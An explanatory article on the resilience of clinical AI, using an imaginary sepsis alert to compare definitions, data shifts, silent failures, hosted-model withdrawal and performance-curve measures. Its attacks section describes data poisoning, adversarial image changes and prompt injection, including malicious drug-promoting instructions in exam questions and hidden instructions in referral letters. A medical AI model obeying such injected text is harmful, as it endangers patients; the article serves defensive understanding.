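# Resilience of AI systems in medicine and other critical domains

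## What does it mean to call an AI system resilient?

A resilient AI system keeps doing the job people need from it when conditions turn bad, or resumes it soon enough. Francis Bacon used the word "resilience" for a body's return to its original state after a force has acted on it, according to *Understanding resilience* (2022), an essay from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that works on safe AI. Ecologists took up the word in the 1970s. Systems engineers, who design large technical systems as wholes, followed around 2006, according to *System Resilience*, a handbook entry by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues. The word gained meanings along the way, and two people who call the same hospital software resilient may mean quite different things.

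*Information technology* (2022), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces forecasts, recommendations, decisions or other outputs toward goals that people have set. In medicine, the core of such a system is often a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to the records of past patients. Once the hospital connects the model to live records, staff act on its outputs for new patients, while conditions keep changing. Laboratories buy new machines, doctors change which tests they order, and new diseases arrive. The usual test scores give little warning of how these changes will affect the model. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* that these scores measure a model only on the test data at hand, and that models get worse over time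 because the world changes.

An imaginary hospital has an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Late treatment makes sepsis deadlier. The alert's model computes a risk score from each patient's vital signs and blood results, and the alert pages a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Four patients a day develop sepsis, and the alert normally catches 80% of them. This percentage, the share of true cases that the alert flags, is its sensitivity. Over ten days the hospital sees 40 cases, of which the alert flags 32 and misses 8. Sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms (an alert that fired for every patient would score 100%), but it is the relevant measure when the concern is missed patients.

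Now suppose the laboratory changes the unit in which it reports lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during sepsis, from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. The same blood now yields a number about nine times smaller. The model scores very sick patients as fairly healthy, and sensitivity drops to 50%. The system doesn't crash and keeps displaying scores, but the alert now flags two patients a day instead of a little over three. Whether this system counts as resilient depends on what happens next and on whose definition we use.

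### What the definitions include

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines resilience in two ways. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, calls AI systems resilient if they can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if they can maintain their functions and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The next paragraph defines resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". An alert that dropped to a simpler, planned mode and stayed there for a month could meet the first definition but would fail the second. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

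NIST's glossary lists around ten more definitions, collected from its own and other US government documents. One covers only attacks, while another also covers accidents and natural events and includes preparation as part of resilience. Several allow a system to operate in a "degraded or debilitated state" as long as it keeps its essential capabilities, and require recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs", which matters for patients.

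Eigner and colleagues condensed these entries into one definition for AI. They define resilience as the ability to reduce the size, impact or duration of disruptive events. Under this definition, the system's owners anticipate such events and prepare for them. The system withstands the disruption, adapts, and keeps operating or quickly resumes, if necessary in a degraded state that still provides essential functions. It then recovers its full capabilities in a time that suits the mission.

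Systems engineers prefer a much shorter definition. ISO and IEC published a standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 9837, in June 2026. The British edition, BSI's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2026), defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity". The draft two years earlier, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering — Systems resilience concepts* (2024), had "when faced with adversity", taken from a 2023 standard on systems modelling, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24641. The definition in the final edition traces back to a 2019 technical report from MITRE, an American research organisation. The change of source did not affect the substance of the definition, and the final edition keeps both notes to it.

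Under the first note, what people require of a system during adversity can differ from what they require on a normal day. The imaginary hospital could decide that it wants 80% of sepsis cases flagged in ordinary times but will accept 60% during a disturbance. After the unit change, the alert flags only 50%, which fails even the lower requirement. Had the change lowered the rate by only ten points, the alert would still have met the lower requirement. The second note adds the ability to anticipate, adapt to, resist or quickly recover from a disruptive event. "Adversity" means anything, actual or possible, that can degrade the required capability, directly or indirectly.

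### Where the definitions part ways

Definitions of resilience differ on whether it includes preparation. Brtis and colleagues contrast a reactive perspective, which covers only what a system does after it meets adversity, with a proactive one, which also counts steps taken beforehand. The resilient systems working group at INCOSE, the international association of systems engineers, wants both. In a 2024 draft, ISO/IEC describes the meaning as having expanded in stages, from recovering, to withstanding stress, to avoiding adversity altogether. Cybersecurity specialists often start with recovery. *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience* (2018) assumes that an attack has already impaired the system and assesses how quickly performance returns.

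There is a decent case for defining resilience only by how a system responds to disturbances. If avoiding them also counts, a hospital with a good firewall could be called resilient because attacks never reached its alert, even though nobody has learned what would happen if one did. But recovery also depends on preparation, since engineers can hardly restore a model in an afternoon unless somebody kept a working copy. Most of the disagreement goes away if resilience means coming through a disturbance and preparation is a means to it. A backup is then a reason to expect that the alert will be resilient.

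It is less clear whether resilience includes learning. Fraunhofer IKS treats adaptation as the core of the idea. An ant colony survives in a new habitat by changing its behaviour, and on this view a driverless car or a medical device should likewise adapt to its surroundings while preserving safety. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, also includes learning to prepare for future disruptions as part of resilience. One of its metrics, the "adaptability delta", is a model's performance after a few worked examples minus its performance with none. This measures quick learning but involves no disruption, so a high score is weak evidence that the system would get through one. An alert that recovered promptly from the unit change was resilient on that occasion even if nobody at the hospital learned anything from it.

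The definitions also differ on how complete recovery has to be. Eigner and colleagues require full capabilities, and one of NIST's two AI definitions requires normal function. The ISO/IEC draft is looser and allows recovery to be smaller than the loss, equal to it, or greater. Suppose the imaginary hospital's engineers repair the alert and it settles at 78%. By the stricter definitions, it has not recovered. But the shortfall is less than one patient in ten days, and if doctors can work with 78%, it seems pedantic to call the episode a failure. Another reason the looser definition fits medicine better is that patients and treatments may have changed permanently, in which case the old level of performance is either unattainable or no longer good enough.

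Some medical research leaves recovery out of its definition of resilience. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, a study of large language models in medicine, resilience means resistance to manipulated prompts. The researchers placed malicious instructions, some promoting a particular drug, in front of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam. A model was resilient if it still picked the right answer. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports a similar test. On a set of 600 questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.3% with nothing added and 30.7% when the researchers inserted one type of misleading context. A warning that the added text might be false raised the second score to 38.3%, but it also lowered the model's score on the unaltered questions by almost four points.

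A drop from 85% to 31% is alarming, and anyone who plans to use such a model in a clinic should know about it. But the experiment ends once the model has answered. It doesn't test whether a colleague would notice the mistake, whether a substitute could take over or whether the model could be repaired, so it measures only one ingredient of resilience in the wider sense. Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence*, found the same narrow focus across AI research. Some authors they reviewed used "resilience" to mean only robustness to attacks, others only robustness to hardware faults, and very few studies looked at more than one aspect at a time.

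### The model or the ward?

A larger disagreement is over whether "resilient" describes the AI model or the organization that uses it. Suppose the hospital's network fails and the alert stops working. Nurses screen every patient by hand with a paper checklist and find 60% of the sepsis cases until the network returns. The hospital met its own requirement throughout the outage, even though the model provided no alerts.

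NIST's definition covers "AI systems, as well as the ecosystems in which they are deployed", which can include the people who work with them, such as nurses. Eigner and colleagues go further, arguing that AI is socio-technical, meaning that people and institutions shape it along with the code, and that no system is resilient if its users fundamentally mistrust it. However, they limit their survey to the technical side. Brtis and colleagues list human participation among the techniques for achieving resilience because a person can think and act in ways the designers did not foresee.

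One recent proposal places resilience in the user. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measures how well a person's final performance holds up or recovers when the AI starts giving bad advice. The same person can be resilient in one task with one AI tool and vulnerable in another, so this resilience is not a personality trait. In sepsis care, for example, a resilient nurse would learn to disregard a reassuring score when her patient is grey and confused.

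In medicine, it is more useful to assess the resilience of the whole ward, including the model and the staff, because a patient with sepsis benefits whichever part of the hospital detects it. But good nurses can compensate for a bad model for years, and a hospital that reports only the combined result may not discover the problem until the nurses are busy elsewhere. It is therefore worth examining the model separately, even when the claim of resilience is about the whole ward.

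### Reliability, robustness and other neighbours

Several older engineering terms overlap with resilience, and the sepsis alert can have most of these properties without being resilient.

Reliability concerns expected conditions, and NIST uses the standard definition of performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An alert whose performance stays near 80% for a year on the data it was built for is reliable, but that record doesn't show how it will perform when the laboratory changes its units. Fraunhofer IKS instead links reliability mostly to internal problems, such as faulty components, and resilience to external changes. This fits poorly with the ISO/IEC draft, in which adversity can also come from inside the system, and the distinction is of little use to a hospital when its server breaks.

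Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a disturbance, and it does not include detection or recovery. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms for critical infrastructure, includes a simple measure of robustness, which is the lowest performance after the event, such as the share of households that still have power after an earthquake. If new thermometers on the wards read slightly low and the sepsis alert's sensitivity drops from 80% to 76%, the alert is robust to the new thermometers. If the laboratory feed breaks instead and sensitivity falls to 20%, the alert is not robust to that failure, but the hospital's sepsis screening is still resilient if an engineer sees the missing values within minutes, the nurses start screening by hand, and the feed is back by evening. The two properties depend on each other. According to *Fundamental Concepts of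 Cyber Resilience*, robustness determines how much damage a disturbance does and resilience determines how quickly the system recovers, and a system with too little robustness often fails beyond recovery.

Fault tolerance is narrower than resilience. The ISO/IEC draft treats it as a technique for continuing to function with certain faults present, and *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026), a paper on AI that runs across many small devices, limits it to faults the designers defined in advance. A second server that takes over when the first one fails makes the alert fault-tolerant, but it would not help if lactate values arrived in the wrong unit, because both servers would receive the same values.

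Experts disagree about whether resilience is part of security or the reverse. NIST defines security as including resilience, along with avoiding and repelling attacks. ISO and IEC count avoidance as part of resilience. Examples make the difference between the two concepts clearer. If a thief copies the patient records behind the alert, the hospital has suffered a serious security breach, but the alert still flags 80% of cases. Passwords and encryption would not have helped with the unit change, because the laboratory made it openly and in good faith.

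Safety is the property most easily mistaken for resilience. In the definition NIST adopts, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Engineers often achieve this by giving the system a safe state, in which it causes no further harm, such as a train coming to a stop. The sepsis alert could shut itself down with a clear notice whenever its inputs look wrong. It would then mislead nobody, but it would also catch none of the day's four cases. Unless somebody else is checking for sepsis, those patients would be in more danger than they were with a mediocre alert.

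### Prepare, absorb, recover, adapt

Many accounts of resilience describe a disturbance in four stages. Moskalenko and colleagues apply these stages to AI, taking them from a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report on natural disasters.

During preparation, before anything has gone wrong, the owners assess risks, simulate disturbances, build in ways to detect them, remove known weaknesses and arrange backups. In the imaginary hospital, they could compare lactate values daily with last month's, store a copy of the working model and keep a stack of paper checklists.

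In the absorption stage, the system has to withstand the disruption. Moskalenko and colleagues describe layered defences, where the next mechanism takes over if the first fails, and a ready-made series of less capable states for when some loss is unavoidable. For the unit change, the first layer might be software that recognises the new unit and converts it. If that fails, the alert could ignore lactate and score patients on the remaining measurements, with the checklist as the last resort. Engineers call this planned reduction in capability graceful degradation.

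Recovery means restoring what was lost in the disturbance as quickly and cheaply as possible. In this case, engineers correct the conversion, test the alert on recent patients and switch it back on. Adaptation then changes the system so that it copes better with the next disturbance. The laboratory might agree to announce every change of units, and the hospital might extend its daily comparison to all the other blood tests.

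The four names leave out detection, a step that AI makes difficult. Absorption and recovery both presuppose that a person or some piece of software has noticed the disturbance. An earthquake is obvious, but a model that has begun to misread lactate goes on producing plausible scores, which engineers call a silent failure. A more detailed scheme by Moskalenko and colleagues has seven phases and makes detection a separate one, between the attempt to prevent degradation and the response to it. The sepsis alert shows why detection deserves its own phase. If the unit change goes unnoticed for five days, during which 20 patients develop sepsis, the alert misses 10 of them instead of the 4 it would have missed at its normal sensitivity. The six additional misses result from the failure to notice the change, and even a perfect repair on the sixth day cannot undo them.

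### A working definition

From here on, resilience means the ability to provide the required function under adverse conditions, or to regain it in time. This definition is close to the 2026 ISO/IEC wording but adds the time limit from NIST's security documents. Preparation and learning are means to resilience. The required function is whatever the system must still deliver under adverse conditions, which may be less than it normally delivers. An adverse condition is any fault, change, outage, misuse or attack that can reduce the system's performance.

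No standard can define "in time", because it depends on what the system does. At four cases a day, a new sepsis patient arrives every six hours on average, so a one-hour gap will usually pass without a missed case, but a one-day gap will not. A system that sorts referral letters could be down all weekend without much harm.

The claim "our alert is resilient" is therefore incomplete. Brtis and colleagues list what a resilience requirement should contain, including the capability and its target value, the adversity, and the time frame. For the imaginary hospital, a complete claim might be that when the laboratory feed fails or changes, the alert and the nurses between them still flag at least 60% of sepsis cases, with no gap longer than an hour, and that sensitivity is back near 80% within a day. A hospital can test whether such a claim is true.

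## What adverse conditions does clinical AI meet?

The change of lactate units at the imaginary hospital is one of many adverse conditions that a clinical AI system can meet. *Resilience-aware MLOps for AI-based medical diagnostic system* (Moskalenko and Kharchenko, 2024) divides disturbances into natural ones, such as noisy data, memory faults and gradual changes in disease, and deliberate attacks. Neither category clearly covers a supplier that withdraws its product, or a hospital that starts using a model on a different kind of patient. Sorting adverse conditions by cause is more practical, because the cause usually determines the repair.

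| Cause | Example at the imaginary hospital | What the ward sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data shift | A new virus fills the wards with feverish patients | Normal-looking scores, more alerts |
| Broken or changed data feed | Lactate arrives in a new unit | Normal-looking scores, fewer alerts |
| Hardware or software fault | A memory error alters numbers inside the model | Wrong scores, or a crash |
| Loss of a hosted service | The outside company that computes the scores shuts down its server | No scores |
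| Changed use | The hospital extends the alert to its maternity ward | Normal-looking scores |
| Attack | An intruder alters blood results before they reach the model | Normal-looking scores |

The groups of adverse conditions overlap, since either a careless software update or an attacker can break a data feed. Loss of the hosted service is the only condition that is always obvious.

### Three kinds of data shift

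Data shift is a change, compared with the training data, in a model's inputs, in how common the outcome is, or in the relation between the two. Write x for the inputs, such as a patient's temperature and lactate, and y for the outcome, here whether the patient has sepsis. The probability of meeting a patient with a particular x and y is p(x, y), which *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* splits in two ways:

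p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each set of measurements is, and p(y) is how common sepsis is. The alert tries to estimate p(y|x), the risk of sepsis for a patient with given measurements. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) names three kinds of shift, each after the term that changes.

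In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a model trained at a general hospital in Boston and then used at a specialist heart centre, where patients may have higher levels of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. If a given level carries the same risk in both places, the model's estimates should stay accurate for the kinds of patients well represented in its training data. The paper warns that predicted risk will rise without a matching rise in emergencies. Strictly speaking, that would mean p(y|x), the risk at a given level, has changed too.

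A prior probability shift is a change in p(y). Suppose the imaginary hospital has 100 patients and a bad winter doubles sepsis from four cases a day to eight, while septic patients look the same as before. The alert's sensitivity is still 80%, but it now misses 16 septic patients in ten days instead of 8. Its risk scores are also too low. The odds of sepsis have risen from 4:96 to 8:92, a factor of about 2.1, and by Bayes' theorem every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A patient to whom the model gives a 20% risk now has a risk of about 34%.

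In a concept shift, the probability of an outcome given the same measurements, p(y|x), changes. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions statins, which lower cholesterol, as an example. Once many people take them, a model that learned from earlier patients misjudges the risk of heart disease, even though treatment has improved and nothing has gone wrong in the hospital.

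A clinical model's performance does not always fall much as the model ages. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 with sepsis, it would miss one more case than before and raise seven more false alarms. Vela and colleagues found some decline over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will get worse.

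### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

COVID-19 caused a far more abrupt shift, which affected a sepsis alert in daily use. More than half of US hospitals use the sepsis model made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Even before the pandemic, between December 2018 and October 2019, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis at Michigan's own hospital while raising alerts on 18% of all patients, Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

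Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so 9% of patients triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so 21% did. Two weeks later, the share was 23%.

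Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues accept that this can explain the higher percentage. But the cancellations can't explain the higher total, which would have stayed at about 953 alerts a day even if none of the absent patients would have set one off. The other 410 presumably came from patients who had COVID-19 or were sicker than those the hospitals usually saw.

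The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, give two reasons. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients in the hospital, p(x). It had also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, p(y|x), because a fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily be due to the virus.

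The letter calls the alerts "spurious", but Wong and colleagues did not test whether they were correct. (The two papers share an author, Karandeep Singh of Michigan, so they are not fully independent.) Whether the alerts were correct may not have mattered much on the ward. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and nurses with no time to spare can't act on so many alerts, even accurate ones. Many hospitals had also built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, so a correct alert could set off the wrong response.

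Giving up an alert that missed two-thirds of cases did fairly little harm, but giving up newer tools may do more. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026 and that, according to its developers, the system has cut deaths by nearly 20% in dozens of hospitals. If that figure holds up, a hospital that had to pause such a tool for several weeks could lose patients it would otherwise have saved.

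### A slower decline among US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients for their risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) compared the score with outcomes from 2017 to 2021, recalculating it for the years before its launch in 2019. Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, the share who were then hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponds to about 18,300 more false alarms. The administration uses this high-risk group to track who receives palliative care, so that measure also became less reliable.

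Nearly all of the decline in the share of correct flags comes from a prior probability shift, a change in how common the outcome is, rather than from the model getting worse. The share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still flagged the top tenth of patients. Even if it had kept finding 48% of those who went into hospital or died, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 14.4%.

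Other results in the study fit this reading. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the pandemic. They also found large changes in 19 of the model's inputs, including hospital stays and telehealth use, but retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the decline.

### Broken and changed data feeds

The patients had changed in spring 2020, but often only the way a hospital records their data changes. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from blood tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its record-keeping program from CareVue to MetaVision, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. Nestor and colleagues, who studied the failure, fixed it by changing how the data entered the model.

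Changes in diagnosis codes cause similar trouble. American hospitals replaced the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which has about 13,000 codes, with the tenth, which has about 68,000. Ellis and colleagues examined the insurance claims of more than 18 million adults around the switch. Finlayson and colleagues report that the frequency of one in six diagnosis categories in that study abruptly rose or fell by more than 20%. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied models that predict death in hospital, using the records of over 40,000 patients at a Boston medical centre. They merged old and new codes into broad common groups, but the data still fell into two distinct periods, before and after the switch, which coincided with worse predictions.

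In mid-2023, monitoring software at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a change in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood. A model used these values to choose which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) presents this as a success for monitoring. A change in one input is a good reason to check whether the model had begun to choose the wrong patients, but it does not by itself show that this had happened.

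A data feed that stops can be worse than one that changes. Depending on how it handles missing data, a sepsis model may give a patient a low risk score merely because there are too few test results. A doctor reassured by that score may then put off ordering the tests. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* calls this a theoretical risk, though one that probably affects most existing sepsis models. If the laboratory feed failed at the imaginary hospital, the alert could show low scores for a whole ward.

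Clinical data also reflect doctors' habits. A sepsis model can learn to treat a lactate order as a warning sign, since doctors tend to order the test when they already suspect sepsis. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* points out that such a model would get worse if the hospital told its doctors to order the test more often. The effect may be large, because Agniel and colleagues (cited by Finlayson and colleagues) found that the timing of the order was more useful for prediction than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests.

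The terms p(x) and p(y|x) from the previous pages describe how a feed has changed but not why. When lactate arrives in a new unit, p(x) changes because all the numbers are smaller, and p(y|x) changes because a reading of 4 used to be reassuring and is now worrying. A new disease can also change both terms, but it may require a new model, while a conversion formula fixes the unit change in minutes.

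### Hardware and software faults

A computer stores a model's "knowledge" in memory as numbers called weights. A memory fault can flip one binary digit of a weight. In a common 32-bit format, flipping a particular digit turns 0.5 into roughly 170 trillion trillion trillion. Moskalenko and colleagues list electromagnetic interference and radiation among the physical causes of such faults. An unsteady power supply can also disturb the processor's clock and corrupt calculations in progress. Some of these errors crash the program, and others produce a wrong score.

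Software faults are easier to overlook when the test data contain the same fault. For about a decade, researchers have used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to train models on past records to recommend treatments for sepsis. According to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026), most of their papers contained a small timing error that sometimes let the model use a later event to predict an earlier one. The test data often had the same error, so the scores looked excellent.

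In simulations, the flawed models recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not improve survival, while corrected models reduced deaths by 8 to 10%. These were research models, and the simulations did not involve real patients, but an error that peer reviewers missed for ten years could also go undetected in a hospital's acceptance test.

Routine maintenance can also cause faults. Finlayson and colleagues warn that an update to the record system can change the definition of a variable. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds changes to the software libraries a model depends on, the code that prepares its inputs and the threshold at which it raises an alert. Any of these changes can affect what a doctor sees even if the model itself stays the same.

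### Changed use

A model can also perform worse when people use it in a new place or in a different way. An algorithm that predicted outcomes for patients with rheumatoid arthritis had an AUC of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public hospital that serves poorer patients. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts exceeded 98% accuracy in its pilot study but fell below 89% in a trial at several hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues report both examples.

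*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on data from elsewhere and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. *Validation is not enough* argues that even a model that stays at one hospital will soon be used under different conditions from those of its original test, because staff change their routines and their records.

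Changes to payment rules can alter clinical data even when the model stays the same. When the US public insurance programmes introduced new codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to record severe sepsis in milder cases, since such a sudden rise in actual cases is unlikely. The predictions of a model trained on the old records would then differ from the new records, and it would be hard to tell which were right.

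The people who use a model may also change. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms seemed to help radiologists in early studies, but some later studies found that radiologists performed worse with it, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to over-reliance. In such a case, the software may work exactly as it did in the test.

### Why nobody notices

Hospitals usually monitor software for availability. A monitoring program might send the sepsis alert a request every minute and check that a score comes back quickly and in the right format. After the unit change, the alert still passes every check but misses half of all cases. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes the same problem in banking, where a model scores a new group of borrowers inaccurately but still processes every application on time. Engineers who run large computer networks call this grey failure, in which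 a component keeps running but does not work properly.

A crash can do less harm than a silent failure. Suppose the imaginary hospital's alert had crashed on the day the unit changed, and the nurses had switched to their paper checklist, which finds 60% of cases. They would have missed 8 of the 20 sepsis patients over five days. Instead, the alert kept running but found only 50% of cases, so it missed 10, and the nurses had no reason to use the checklist.

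Shelby goes further and claims that AI makes grey failure the normal case. The claim is based on how models work rather than on a count of incidents, and hospital servers also crash. But there are good reasons to expect failures in medicine to go unnoticed. Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, draws on incident reports about health software in general. Automation hides whether information is complete or correct, and an error made at one step may surface much later in another department. Staff also work around faulty software. A nurse who stops trusting the alert and reads the lactate results herself protects her patients, but if she doesn't report the problem, the engineers will still believe that the alert works.

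It is hard to know how often clinical AI fails. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This should reveal more cases, though staff can only report errors they notice. Software that compares new data with old can help them notice errors, but *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* finds that many institutions deploy AI without lasting arrangements for monitoring it.

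### Hosted models that change or disappear

When a hospital uses a large language model, for instance to draft discharge summaries, the model often runs on the supplier's computers and the hospital connects to it over the internet. The hospital then depends on the supplier, which can change or withdraw the model.

Unannounced changes can also cause an AI system to fail silently. Shelby lists them alongside data shift as a reason a model's answers can get worse while the service appears healthy. Suppose a hospital has checked 500 draft summaries and found that the model reliably includes drug allergies. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer one that writes better prose but sometimes leaves out an allergy. The hospital's check no longer applies, and nobody there knows it. A doctor who suspected a change would struggle to prove it, because many language models can give different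 answers to the same request on the same day.

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for every clinical release. A hospital using a hosted model can do this only if the supplier lets it stay on one version, and even then the supplier may eventually retire that version.

Withdrawal is at least easy to notice. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, a language model from the American company Anthropic, lasted about 18 days in 2026. Whether it interrupted any clinical work is unclear. A hospital that relied on the model for its discharge summaries would have needed another way to write them for two and a half weeks, and so would every other hospital with the same supplier. A broken server affects one hospital, which can perhaps borrow help from its neighbours. When a shared supplier fails, the neighbours are in the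 same position. (An outage of a hospital's whole computer network is a different problem, because it also takes away the records that staff would use instead.)

### Attacks

Attackers can tamper with the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. They might plant false records that make a useless drug look effective. Moskalenko and colleagues point out that developers sometimes leave data collection or even model-building to outside parties they do not control. Inspecting the finished model does little to reveal tampering, because its code can be sound and people cannot interpret its millions of weights. The damage shows only when the model gives wrong answers, which a careful attacker could make rare.

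Other attacks alter the input. Because an image has so many pixels, an attacker can make tiny changes to many of them that together mislead the model but are invisible to a doctor. Moskalenko and Kharchenko count this among the main threats to diagnostic systems. Accidental changes can have a similar effect. Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial system for detecting skin cancer on the same spots before and after the skin was marked with a surgical pen. Its specificity, the share of harmless spots it correctly clears, differed by up to 40%, according to Finlayson and colleagues.

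An attacker can put malicious instructions into the text given to a language model. As part of a larger test, *Ensuring Safety and Trust* tested 11 models on 100 exam-style questions with such instructions. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Medical experts who answered a sample of the questions did clearly better. Meditron-70B, a model with special medical training, did particularly badly compared with the experts, perhaps because the extra training had weakened its earlier safety training. Giving the models the same written guidance as the experts made almost no difference.

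These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resist such instructions better. The weakness probably remains, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did so badly with misleading context in the 2026 test, although misleading a model is not quite the same as giving it instructions. Exam questions also understate what an attack could do in a hospital. If a model only answers questions, a doctor may catch its wrong answers. But if it reads referral letters and can book appointments or order tests, an instruction hidden in a letter could lead it to act before anyone has read its output.

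## How is resilience measured?

Engineers measure resilience by plotting a system's performance over time, from before a disturbance until after recovery. They often call the plot a resilience curve, although *A resilience glossary shaped by context* recommends "performance curve", because the vertical axis usually shows performance. The idea may go back to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues, according to *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023). In the simplest curve, performance drops at once and then recovers in a straight line. This forms a triangle below the normal level, and Bruneau and colleagues used its area as the measure of loss.

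For the imaginary hospital's sepsis alert, the vertical axis shows sensitivity and the horizontal axis shows days. A real curve would be jagged because, with four cases a day, a single day's sensitivity can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The hospital would have to average over a week or more to smooth it. The example below uses smooth numbers.

### Two alerts over 100 days

System A is the sepsis alert from the earlier sections. It catches 80% of sepsis cases until day 20, when the laboratory changes the unit for lactate and sensitivity falls to 50%. Nobody notices for 15 days, a delay that depends on how the hospital monitors the alert. Engineers then switch to a fallback, which is whatever does the AI system's work while it is impaired. Here it is a version of the alert that ignores lactate and catches 70% of cases. It runs for 25 days while they repair and test the original, which then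 works normally for the last 40 days.

System B is a different alert that relies less on lactate. The same change lowers its sensitivity only to 65%, but nobody notices, so it stays there for the remaining 80 days.

Moskalenko and colleagues list the measures engineers commonly take from such a curve. Response time is the time between the disturbance and a response to it. Recovery time is how long performance takes to return to the desired level. The maximum drop is the largest fall below normal, and the total loss is the area between the curve and the normal level. The recovery rate is the slope of the curve as it climbs, which on average equals the maximum drop divided by the recovery time.

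The integral score combines depth and duration. It divides the area under the actual curve by the area that normal performance would have produced over the same period:

R = ∫₀ᵀ C(t) dt / ∫₀ᵀ C₀(t) dt

Here C(t) is performance at time t, C₀(t) is normal performance, and T is the length of the period. A score of 1 means that the disturbance caused no loss of performance.

For System A, the area is 20 × 0.80 + 15 × 0.50 + 25 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.80 = 73. Normal performance would have given 100 × 0.80 = 80, so the score is 73/80, or 0.91. At four cases a day, the shortfall of 7 means 28 extra missed patients, on top of the 80 that the alert would have missed anyway. For System B, the area is 20 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.65 = 68, which gives a score of 0.85 and 48 extra missed patients.

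| Measure | System A | System A, noticed after 5 days | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 15 days | 5 days | No response |
| Recovery time | 25 days | 25 days | No recovery |
| Maximum drop | 30 points | 30 points | 15 points |
| Average recovery rate | 1.2 points a day | 1.2 points a day | None |
| Extra missed patients | 28 | 16 | 48 |
| Integral score | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

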